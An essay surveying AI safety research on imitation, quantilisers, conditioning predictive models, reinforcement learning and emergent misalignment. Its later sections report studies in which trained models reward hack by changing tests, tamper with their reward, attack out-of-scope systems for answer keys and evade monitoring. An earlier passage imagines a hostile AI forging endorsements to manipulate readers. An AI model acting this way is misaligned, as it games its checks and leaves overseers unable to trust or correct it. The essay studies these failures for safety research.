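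The guarantee also requires the true model of the person to be in the set, which they admit is often unrealistic. Developers have to choose an α well below the true model's initial weight without knowing what that weight is. A smaller α is safer but leads to more disagreement among the models and more questions for the person.

Nobody has an efficient way to compute the pessimistic imitator for language models. An ensemble of ordinary models could stand in for the serious models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this when catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

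### What the person could not have done

Commenters on LessWrong objected that the remedy works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. One argued that a reward can apply where imitation gives no guidance. For example, we might reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no person would have taken. Another replied that if we know enough about a new situation to trust the reward there, we can probably also predict what normal behaviour would be.

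Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection. They expect their approach to lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and offer no route to the best possible performance. A policy can still outperform a person by choosing well among the things that person might do. In a game where an expert finds the best move a tenth of the time, a policy that finds it on 20 turns in a row diverges from the expert by 46 nats, even though it makes only moves the expert would consider. A limit of 10 nats would allow only four such moves. The limit that restrains bad behaviour therefore also restrains skill, and a long task needs a higher limit.

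Cohen and Hutter had made a similar forecast in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), about an agent that pursues rewards but assumes the worst about what it doesn't understand. They proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its human mentor, but argued only informally that it would do modestly better.

### Asking for help and waiting for agreement

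Later work has mostly developed the theory of asking for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that learning by trial and error is reliable only if no error is catastrophic, and recommends that AI systems in high-stakes uses have a supervisor they can ask. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that asking for help can work even when some mistakes are permanent. Their agent applies a mentor's answers to similar situations. Its total shortfall in reward and its number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so it asks less and less often on average.

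Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the imitator's weakness as a safeguard. A learner that considers every program can't rule out that a new event will be followed by maximising behaviour, but it also can't rule out disaster. Their agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that rewards as low as −L are possible. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. A mentor takes over when the value the agent predicts falls to −1 or below. If L is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of receiving −1,000 from then on is enough to trigger this.

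Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimisation never triggers an event E before a mentor does, if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C) for some constant C. More complicated events therefore require a larger L, which doubles with each extra bit in the event's description. Their upper limit on how often the agent hands over control for safety grows at least in proportion to L. Like the pessimistic imitator, this agent can't be computed exactly, and they have not tested an approximation. The agent also avoids harmless new events as readily as harmful ones, and it might build a successor that lacks the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

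*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical related method that needs several models but no mentor. The algorithm draws an output from one of k models, chosen at random, and computes the output's probability under all of them. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. The risk of a harmful output is then at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and nobody needs to know which models those are or what counts as harmful.

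With two models and s = 1, suppose one model produces a sabotaged program half the time and the other gives it a probability of one in a trillion. The method accepts the program about four times in every trillion times it is sampled. But harmless models can also differ, and then the method may return no answer. If each model gives 1% of its probability at every token to words that the other never uses, their distributions over 1,000 tokens overlap by only 0.004%, and with R = 50 the method returns no answer 99.8% of the time. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Models trained on the same people's behaviour might overlap more, but they could also give the same unwarranted probability to simple acts.

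## Is asking for a good outcome safer than maximising a score?

The pessimistic imitator and consensus sampling both use several models to restrain an optimiser. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simpler restraint in 2015. Her agent, the quantiliser, ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top few per cent. Another proposal uses no score, and instead has developers write the beginning of a document that would normally lead to the result they want, which a predictive model then continues.

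### A random choice from the top 1%

Let D(a) be the base policy's probability of act a, and let q be the fraction of probability that the quantiliser keeps (a number here, not a model). An act in the top fraction gets the probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q

and the other acts get zero, except that an act on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. No act can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was. If c(a) is the harm done by act a, and c(a) is never negative, then

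sum of Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · sum of D(a)·c(a)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy, and this bound holds even if nobody knows in advance which acts are harmful.

With q = 0.01, a quantiliser takes an act with a base probability of one in a million with a probability of at most one in ten thousand, even if the proxy ranks that act above everything else. The quantiliser's KL divergence from the base policy is log 100, or about 4.6 nats, because every act it might take is 100 times as probable as before. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would protect us much less, because it would let a policy take the one-in-a-million act 38% of the time if the policy left its other choices nearly unchanged.

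Best-of-100 also makes no act more than 100 times as probable, but it scores lower on average than the quantiliser. If proxy rewards follow a bell curve, best-of-100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantiliser. Taylor proved that no policy with the same 100-fold limit can score higher on average than the quantiliser. The quantiliser gives the best act 100 times its old probability, then does the same for the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which yields the highest average score the limit allows.

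With a language model, a developer could draw 1,000 answers and pick one of the ten best at random. If each answer has probability p of containing a flaw, an average of 1,000p answers will be flawed. Each of those has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the probability of picking a flawed answer is again at most 100p. Drawing a million answers and picking at random from the best 10,000 gives the same limit, but picking the single best of a million (best-of-n) could make the flaw a million times as common.

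### What the ceiling leaves open

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, warns that the method depends strongly on the base distribution. If an imitator deletes the company's backups in one decision in a thousand, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 may delete them in one in ten, however rarely the person being imitated would.

The bound also covers only harms. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the proxy leaves out benefits too. Suppose half of a doctor's usual treatments have an unmeasured benefit of 1 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 1, so these effects cancel out on average. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 chooses only harmful treatments. The expected harm has only doubled, as the bound allows, but the benefits that offset it are gone. Carey proves that if these unmeasured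 effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

The factor compounds when harm requires several unusual choices. Suppose disabling a power station's safety system takes five unusual acts in a row, and an engineer takes each with a probability of one in a thousand. The engineer completes the sequence once in 10^15 attempts. An agent that quantilises each decision with q = 0.01 could take each act 10% of the time and complete the sequence once in 100,000 attempts, ten billion times as often. Repetition matters less when a single act does the damage, because the engineer's own risk also adds up over many decisions and the agent's is at most 100 times as large.

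Developers can avoid the multiplication by quantilising whole plans, so that the factor of 100 covers everything the agent does. But like a tight KL limit, this leaves little room for skill, because reliably making two moves that an expert finds only a tenth of the time each uses up the whole factor.

A task that needs a very rare act needs a very small q. If a base policy designs a working drug once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 does so at most once in ten thousand. To succeed most of the time, it needs a q of about one in a million, which lets any other act become up to a million times as probable. At any q, working drugs and faked trial results that score equally well keep their original proportions, as they do with a pass-or-fail reward under a KL penalty. If fakes are more common than working drugs under the base policy, they stay more common.

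*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent in environments with many steps, where some states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is high but their true reward is zero. The agent chooses at random among states whose observed reward meets a threshold. If 1,000 states qualify and ten are corrupt, it settles in a corrupt one 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser might go straight to the worst state. This advantage disappears if the corrupt states have much higher observed rewards than the other states, because a high threshold then admits mostly corrupt states.

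### Small tests

There seem to be few direct tests of quantilising, and the best-documented one used simple games. Carey collected human demonstrations for three tasks, ranked them by a deliberately flawed proxy reward and trained networks to copy only the top fraction. In one task, Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent leaned over and fell.

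| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | Quantiliser against the optimiser | Quantiliser against plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Better | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Better | Better at the strictest setting |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Better | Somewhat worse |

In pinball, the true objective also penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. This was the only task in which Taylor's guarantee applied, yet the quantiliser did better in Hopper. The comparison with imitation is the more important one, because a developer who distrusts the proxy can always copy people instead. According to the paper's results, the strict setting that won in Hopper kept 1% of the demonstrations, but the methods section lists no setting below 12.5%. If 1% is right, the network learned from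 only about 38 examples.

Nobody seems to have trained a large language model as a quantiliser. A researcher replying to a reader in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, said that how to train one is an open problem. Sampling 1,000 answers avoids that problem for short texts, but an agent would have to write 1,000 complete plans and score them without carrying any out.

The closest experiments with recent models use soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β·score). Setting β = 0 gives a random pick, and a very large β gives ordinary best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger, and offers a procedure for finding it. The procedure does not need access to the language model but, unlike a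 quantiliser's guarantee, it needs true rewards for a set of example answers.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. With 75 candidate actions at each choice, no single β gave both the most safely completed tasks and the fewest safety violations under every kind of scoring error. The paper calls the improvement from soft selection modest. These results are some evidence that milder selection is not enough by itself, but soft best-of-n still favours the highest scores within its sample, so they do not show how a quantiliser would have performed.

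### Asking for a document that contains the answer

Quantilising is a form of conditioning, because sampling from the top 1% gives the same distribution as sampling from the base policy and discarding everything below the threshold. With a language model, developers can also condition on a description by putting it in the prompt.

In 2022, the writer known as janus gave an influential account of language models as simulators. In this account, a model is more like a law of physics than a person. The characters in its text can have goals, but the rule that continues the text applies equally to an honest scientist and a swindler. Evan Hubinger and colleagues largely accept this view in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, but they doubt that a capable model could simulate one author at a time. What people write depends on the world around them, so predicting it well also requires a model of that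 world.

A prompt is then evidence about the unseen world the text comes from, including events before it was written. If we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we conclude that it was already there yesterday. But a prompt can only determine what appears in a document, not whether the document is right. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model began by writing that there is no single solution. When they added the name of ARC, a research group, and the words "Technical Report", it wrote an introduction promising a full solution.

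We can use invented numbers to consider whether the second prompt produced a better attempt or only a more confident claim. Suppose mistaken or joking authors are 1,000 times as likely to write a report with this title as authors who have solved the problem, and a hostile AI trying to manipulate its readers is twice as likely to write one as authors who have solved it. We then add endorsements from five well-known researchers to the prompt. Authors who have solved the problem would have these endorsements half the time, mistaken or joking authors would have them once in a thousand times, and the hostile AI could always forge them.

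| Who wrote the report | Weight, title only | Share | Weight, with endorsements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken or joking people | 1,000 | 99.7% | 1 | 29% |
| People with a real solution | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 14% |
| A hostile AI | 2 | 0.2% | 2 | 57% |

The endorsements make a real solution about 140 times as likely, but they also make the hostile AI the most likely explanation. A model that predicts well would therefore continue the text as the hostile AI would. The result could be dangerous even if the model itself is neither hostile nor especially clever.

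### Authors who are not people

Hubinger and colleagues consider this the main danger of conditioning. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly the work of human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game must have come from a computer. The better the result we describe, the less likely a person produced it.

They derive a limit from the assumption that a hostile superintelligence could fake any observation. Let h be the model's probability that such an AI already exists, and let p be its probability that people would produce what the prompt describes. Given the prompt, the model's probability that the hostile AI produced what it describes is then roughly h/(h + p). If h is one in ten thousand, this probability is about 1% for a request that people would fulfil once in a hundred cases and about 99% for one they would fulfil once in a million.

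Several remedies run into the same limit. Developers could describe a world in which AI progress has stalled, for instance after a disaster at the chip factories, but such a disaster is improbable, which makes p smaller. They could ask for a year's research and feed it back in to obtain the next year's, but the improbabilities multiply. Making separate requests avoids this, but each one adds another chance of a hostile author. Training only on old text lowers h but leaves out much of what makes the model useful. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from such models, but that it will not be safe far beyond that level.

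I think the inference is sound, but the size of h is very uncertain. Current models may give more weight to a more ordinary explanation, that the text is fiction. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. It did so erratically, and could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. In another sample, the model wrote an essay on the future of AI that ended with a line crediting "an AI writer". These informal trials used models that had been trained further after learning to predict text, so they illustrate the theory but hardly test it.

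### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model that learns only from human writing need not be limited to human-level ability. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list that gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Its writer could easily choose the primes first and multiply them. A model that sees the product first must factorise it to predict the primes, which nobody can do for very large numbers. Similarly, an actress who can predict exactly which mistakes you will make does not have to be as error-prone as you are.

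Paul Christiano agreed that it is best to think of these models as predictors, but he doubted that the difficulty of a task tells us much about a system that is far from perfect at it. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program that wins a third of its games has learned nothing remarkable. He also asked whether a model is most useful when it predicts an event directly or when it predicts a person reasoning about the event step by step. To the extent that predicting the reasoning works better, the model's ability comes from copying human thought. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, added that the easiest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them.

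The disagreement matters more for conditioning than for sampling. A perfect predictor's ordinary samples have the same distribution as human text, even if it produces them in an inhuman way. But if we give it the product of two large primes and ask for the primes, it does something no person can. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought the question "academic in 2024", because developers were by then also using synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

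### When conditioning turns into maximising

Two readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about how well a model trained only on human chess games would play. One expected Stockfish, a leading chess program, to beat it easily, because the model would learn how people play and not how to win. The other, Tom Shlomi, pointed out that some game records name the winner before listing the moves. Starting a record with "White wins" might therefore produce superhuman play from a good enough predictor.

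A small calculation suggests that one such line would change less than Shlomi hoped. Let people play a strong move 10% of the time and an ordinary one 90% of the time, and let White then win 60% and 50% of games respectively. Given that White wins, the probability of the strong move is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 12%

A maximiser would play it every time. We can get closer to that by conditioning on stronger evidence, such as the same move leading to a win in each of n independent continuations of the game. The two weights become 0.1 × 0.6^n and 0.9 × 0.5^n, and the strong move's probability rises to 81% for n = 20 and 99.9% for n = 50. The resulting policy is also the best one under a KL penalty if the reward is the logarithm of the chance of winning and the penalty's strength is 1/n. Conditioning therefore approaches maximising as n grows, just as a quantiliser becomes a maximiser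 when q is so small that only the top-scoring act remains.

Short of that limit, conditioning on a flawed score gives very different results from maximising it. Suppose 100 equally probable plans pass a test, of which 99 are honest and one is a fraud with a slightly higher score. Conditioning on passing the test returns the fraud 1% of the time, while maximising the score returns it every time. Conditioning is safer here because most of the passing plans are honest. It loses this advantage when most of them are frauds, which can happen with filtering when the score's errors are heavy-tailed.

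A quantiliser's developers know how much they have narrowed the base model's choices, because they choose q, but someone writing a prompt usually doesn't know how much it narrows them. A 100-token prompt that averages three nats of surprisal per token has a probability of e^(−300), and the corresponding ceiling of e^300 is too high to rule anything out. Most of that improbability comes from harmless details of wording, but we can't tell from the probability alone how much comes from asking for something that people would never have written.

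## Does reinforcement learning make language models less human-like?

Many language models are now trained at length with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it produced the reasoning models that write out a long chain of thought before answering. Because the reward depends only on the result, training could change anything the model learned from human text, as long as the change does not make the result worse.

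### Rewards from a program

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure. The model writes several attempts at each problem. A verifier, a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

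Style affects a verifier's score less than a reward model's, but a verifier checks very little. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score.

The KL penalty has become optional in this kind of training. Yue and colleagues left it out when they compared six algorithms, to avoid constraining learning. Two earlier recipes, DAPO and Oat-Zero, also omitted it. No one seems to have systematically counted how many recent recipes keep it.

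Some of the remaining penalties are also very weak. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty strength β of 0.001 with rewards between 0 and 1. The best policy can then make an output up to e^1000 times as likely as it was in the starting model, so the penalty rules out almost nothing. If these models stay close to human text, the penalty is probably not the main reason.

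### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model solves only the first, so pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

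Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

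Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

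Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 did not preserve the range of solvable problems. Accuracy on single attempts was similar with and without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower with it. Distillation, which here means training on reasoning written by a stronger model, did extend the range, raising pass@k well above the base model's. The smaller model therefore learned more than it could have from its own samples.

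*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found, for training that follows a curriculum. A calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a solution takes three unusual steps, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The base model completes all three once in a billion attempts, so training on the whole problem would almost never produce a reward. If the model first practises each step on easier problems until it succeeds half the time, it completes all three in one attempt out of eight. Each stage only makes existing behaviour more common, but the base model would almost never have shown the final behaviour.

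Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training could let a model do things its base model can't. Their models were also small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the largest training runs.

Even if the results apply, they offer limited reassurance about safety. Yue and colleagues count a solution as within the base model's reach if it appears at least once in 128 or 1,024 samples. Training that turns such a solution into the usual answer makes it hundreds of times as common. A harmful shortcut that the base model takes once in a thousand attempts would also count as within reach, and training could make it common too.

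### Learning from one's own samples

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest why reinforcement learning can stay close to the base model without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They used either reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

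Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples and uses wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately using two other methods. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, and it preserved old skills about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. The other used right and wrong answers from outside sources, and it caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The difference in forgetting therefore comes from on-policy training, in which the model learns from what it currently produces.

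They also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a pass-or-fail reward leads to the policy that, of all those that always pass, has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model can represent any distribution, this policy is the same as the starting model with its failing outputs filtered out. A model that originally passed 10% of the time then moves only log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, and its correct answers keep their original proportions relative to each other.

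I doubt that ordinary training keeps these proportions. The proof treats training as repeated reweighting, with the model fitted to the reweighted samples each time, whereas developers take small gradient steps. Suppose each answer y has its own adjustable score and a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. If J is the model's total probability of passing, the gradient of J with respect to a correct answer's score is

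π(y)·(1 − J)

The scores of common correct answers therefore rise faster than those of rare ones. If a model gives two correct answers 20% and 2% of the time and one wrong answer 78% of the time, filtering keeps the first answer ten times as common as the second. Following the gradient makes it about 50 times as common by the time the model is right 90% of the time, and about 170 times as common at 99%. Language models share their parameters between answers, so the real effect could be larger or smaller, but it may help explain why the trained models lost some rare solutions.

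Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting closely tracked KL(q||π) on the new task, where q is the starting model and π the trained one. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image task and 71% in the language model experiments, though they say it is unknown how this relationship behaves at the scale of the largest models. This direction of the divergence averages over what the starting model would have done. Like the training loss of a generative model, it therefore rises when behaviour is lost but hardly changes when rare new behaviour is added. Good scores on old tests therefore don't show that training has added nothing harmful.

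### What the reward leaves out

Experiments by Damani and colleagues show more directly how human-like style can disappear. They trained a model to fix faulty programs and told it not to rewrite everything from scratch. When it was rewarded only for passing tests, it learned to rewrite the programs anyway, while human programmers usually make small changes.

In a second task, a model wrote stories and received a reward when an AI judge preferred its story to a human-written one. More than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories. Thirty percent were overwritten, compared with almost none of the stories from the other training methods. Training the model on human stories beforehand did not prevent these changes.

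To bring human qualities back, Damani and colleagues added a GAN-style discriminator that keeps learning as the model changes. The reward is the verifier's 1 or 0 multiplied by the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the output. If half of the model's stories are ominous and a tenth of people's are, an ideal GAN discriminator would give an ominous story about a 17% probability of being written by a person, and any other story about 64%. The reward is therefore lower for outputs with a feature that the model overuses, even if the judge favours that feature.

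In the programming task, this method raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the edits closely matched human ones in size. In the story task, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Ordinary training won slightly more often, but its stories were much less varied. Keeping the model near its starting point with a KL penalty of up to 0.01 preserved less of the human style and limited the gain in quality.

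Their third task had a deliberately faulty verifier, which the model could satisfy by changing the tests instead of solving an arithmetic problem. With ordinary training, the model cheated more than 96% of the time at every KL setting they tried. With the discriminator, cheating fell to 1% and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The demonstrations came from another language model, and a tenth of them contained cheating. If the trained model cheated every time, an ideal discriminator would score a cheating answer at 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, and reward an honest one almost fully.

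This protection works best when cheating is far more common in the trained model's outputs than in the demonstrations. A kind of cheating too rare for the discriminator to detect could survive. Damani and colleagues say their method will not always prevent reward hacking.

The discriminator can also learn the wrong signs of human writing. When given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training. Damani and colleagues got steadier results by giving it summaries of plot, style and tone instead. *Echo-N1* (2025), which describes training a conversational model, reports severe reward hacking when a classifier of human-sounding speech supplied the reward.

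Extra rewards based on simple measurements can repair some of the damage, but only in features that someone thought to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trained a model using a reward from a language model that graded writing against a rubric. The grade rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 10 for human writing, but sentence length, paragraphing and semicolon use moved away from human habits. Adding rewards that a program computed from these features moved them back towards the human range, and the grade stayed at 8.2. This suggests that these features had little effect on the grade.

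### Reasoning that nobody grades

The chain of thought has even less protection than the final output against becoming less human-like. Damani and colleagues removed the chain of thought before passing the program to the discriminator, and a verifier that checks answers doesn't evaluate it either. Training could therefore replace ordinary prose with any text that helps the model reach the right answer, including text that people can't follow.

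In a small test, Yue and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning still wrote responses like those its base model was most likely to write. They took responses to two contest problems from a model with 7 billion parameters, before and after the training, and measured their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so low values mean predictable text.

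However, an average over tokens can hide a few strange words. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.5 nats, which gives a perplexity of 1.65. If ten of those tokens become bizarre, with a surprisal of 10 nats each, the perplexity rises only to 1.81. Two problems are also too few to show how reasoning changes in much longer training.

The content of the reasoning can change even when the language remains ordinary. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers. The original model's reasoning often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After training, it sometimes referred instead to other characters, including a "bad boy persona".

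### Emergent misalignment

Those experiments extend a 2025 discovery by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their result does not by itself show what reinforcement learning does.

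According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the effect did not appear in their controls, where models were trained on secure code or on insecure code that the requests presented as educational. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with four openly available models. They trained the models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Another language model judged between 17% and 35% of the answers to be misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on examples of good advice from the same fields.

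Both teams found that human-written text was less effective at making models misaligned. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment from such text only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that training models on web documents about villains and domination did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents did.

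In their reinforcement learning experiments, Wang and colleagues used one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and, as a control, another that rewarded accurate ones. Training with the first grader produced significant misalignment in many of the fields they tested, and more of it in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, this result suggests that the model already had some representation of malicious behaviour, which the training brought out.

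However, developers are more likely to reward cheating by accident than to build a grader that deliberately rewards bad advice, and Wang and colleagues report a milder result for accidental rewards. After reward hacking on real coding tasks, models did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

Emergent misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on about 200 harmless examples, after which it no longer showed misalignment on their tests. Inoculation prompting, another proposed defence, adds instructions during training that request or permit the bad behaviour. This resembles the control with educational code, where the request made the insecure code acceptable.

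### Cheating in production training

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of reward hacking in production training. Vetter and colleagues cite it among the evidence that reinforcement learning with a flawed reward can cause emergent misalignment.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, tested the idea on a much larger model than most of those above. They trained a model in the class of Claude Opus, Anthropic's line of large models, extensively with reinforcement learning in 80 production environments that they knew it could exploit. They consider this a plausible picture of what could happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

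The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved more seriously in simulated tests, where it attacked systems outside the permitted scope to obtain an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Its reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. In tests with no clear grader and no harmful option that would score well, it appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task.

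As a control, they ran the same simulations with the model from before this training, and it never carried out an unauthorised attack. This shows that the training caused the change, but the comparison alone doesn't show how much was due to cheating and how much to the large amount of extra reinforcement learning. Training the same model for as long in repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate the two effects.

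Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to real security incidents involving AI models in 2026. In its assessment of such incidents, Anthropic reports that audits before release did not warn it of misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Qi and colleagues recommend searching training environments for exploits, monitoring what models do during training, and using inoculation prompting to limit the harm from cheating that still occurs.

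### Characters or the pursuit of reward

One explanation of these results is that training selects among characters that the model learned from human text. This fits the view of language models as simulators and can explain the results of the controls in the insecure-code experiment. Suppose a malicious character starts out a thousand times less likely than a careful assistant. Suppose also that the malicious character would give a certain harmful answer 50% of the time, and the assistant 1%. Each such answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so after three the odds are 125 to 1 in its favour. If the user asks for insecure code for a lesson, both characters would supply it, so the answer leaves the odds unchanged. Real training moves in smaller steps and needs many more examples, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

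Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the model's activity before and after training on bad advice and found a feature that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the trained versions.

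Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening one of these features made 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, almost twice the highest rate from training. Features picked at random from those that training had changed most almost never had such an effect. The web documents that activated the harmful features often involved villainous characters or domination.

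The rival explanation is that reinforcement learning gradually replaces imitation with the pursuit of reward. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised this possibility in 2025. Human text would shape the model's behaviour early in training, but its influence would fade as the model learned what scores well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current task, and warns that similar motives are about as plausible but carry different risks.

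The two explanations lead us to expect different behaviour, as the next table shows.

| Test | If training selects a character | If training creates pursuit of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with no apparent grader | Misconduct continues, because the character is the same | Misconduct mostly disappears |
| Type of misconduct | Familiar from stories and online text | Anything that scores well, even without a human precedent |
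| Permitting the exploit during training | Much less misconduct elsewhere | Little change, because the exploit still earns reward |
| Much more reinforcement learning | Behaviour settles on one recognisable character | Behaviour becomes less and less human-like |

Emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning fits the first explanation well. The models gave malicious answers to casual questions even when malice brought no reward, and the educational framing prevented this. The model that Qi and colleagues trained looks more like a reward-seeker, because it behaved well when misconduct brought no reward.

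This evidence doesn't rule out a character in the second case. Human writing describes many people who will do anything for a good mark but are otherwise pleasant, and training could have selected one of them. An experiment would count against every account based on characters only if it found behaviour that no plausible person would show. Supporters of those accounts would have to say in advance which characters they mean, or they could explain any result afterwards.

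Everyday use provides weaker evidence. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models that aim to look successful and put little effort into writing or conceptual work that is very hard to check. A reward-seeker might behave this way, but so might a model that had little useful practice on such tasks. The essay also suggests these two problems have partly different causes.

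Good behaviour can also have different motives. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably want to please the grader for its own sake rather than as a step towards a hidden goal. If developers reward aligned behaviour, such a model could learn that the grader wants alignment and behave well only to please it. That good behaviour might not carry over to uses without a clear grader.

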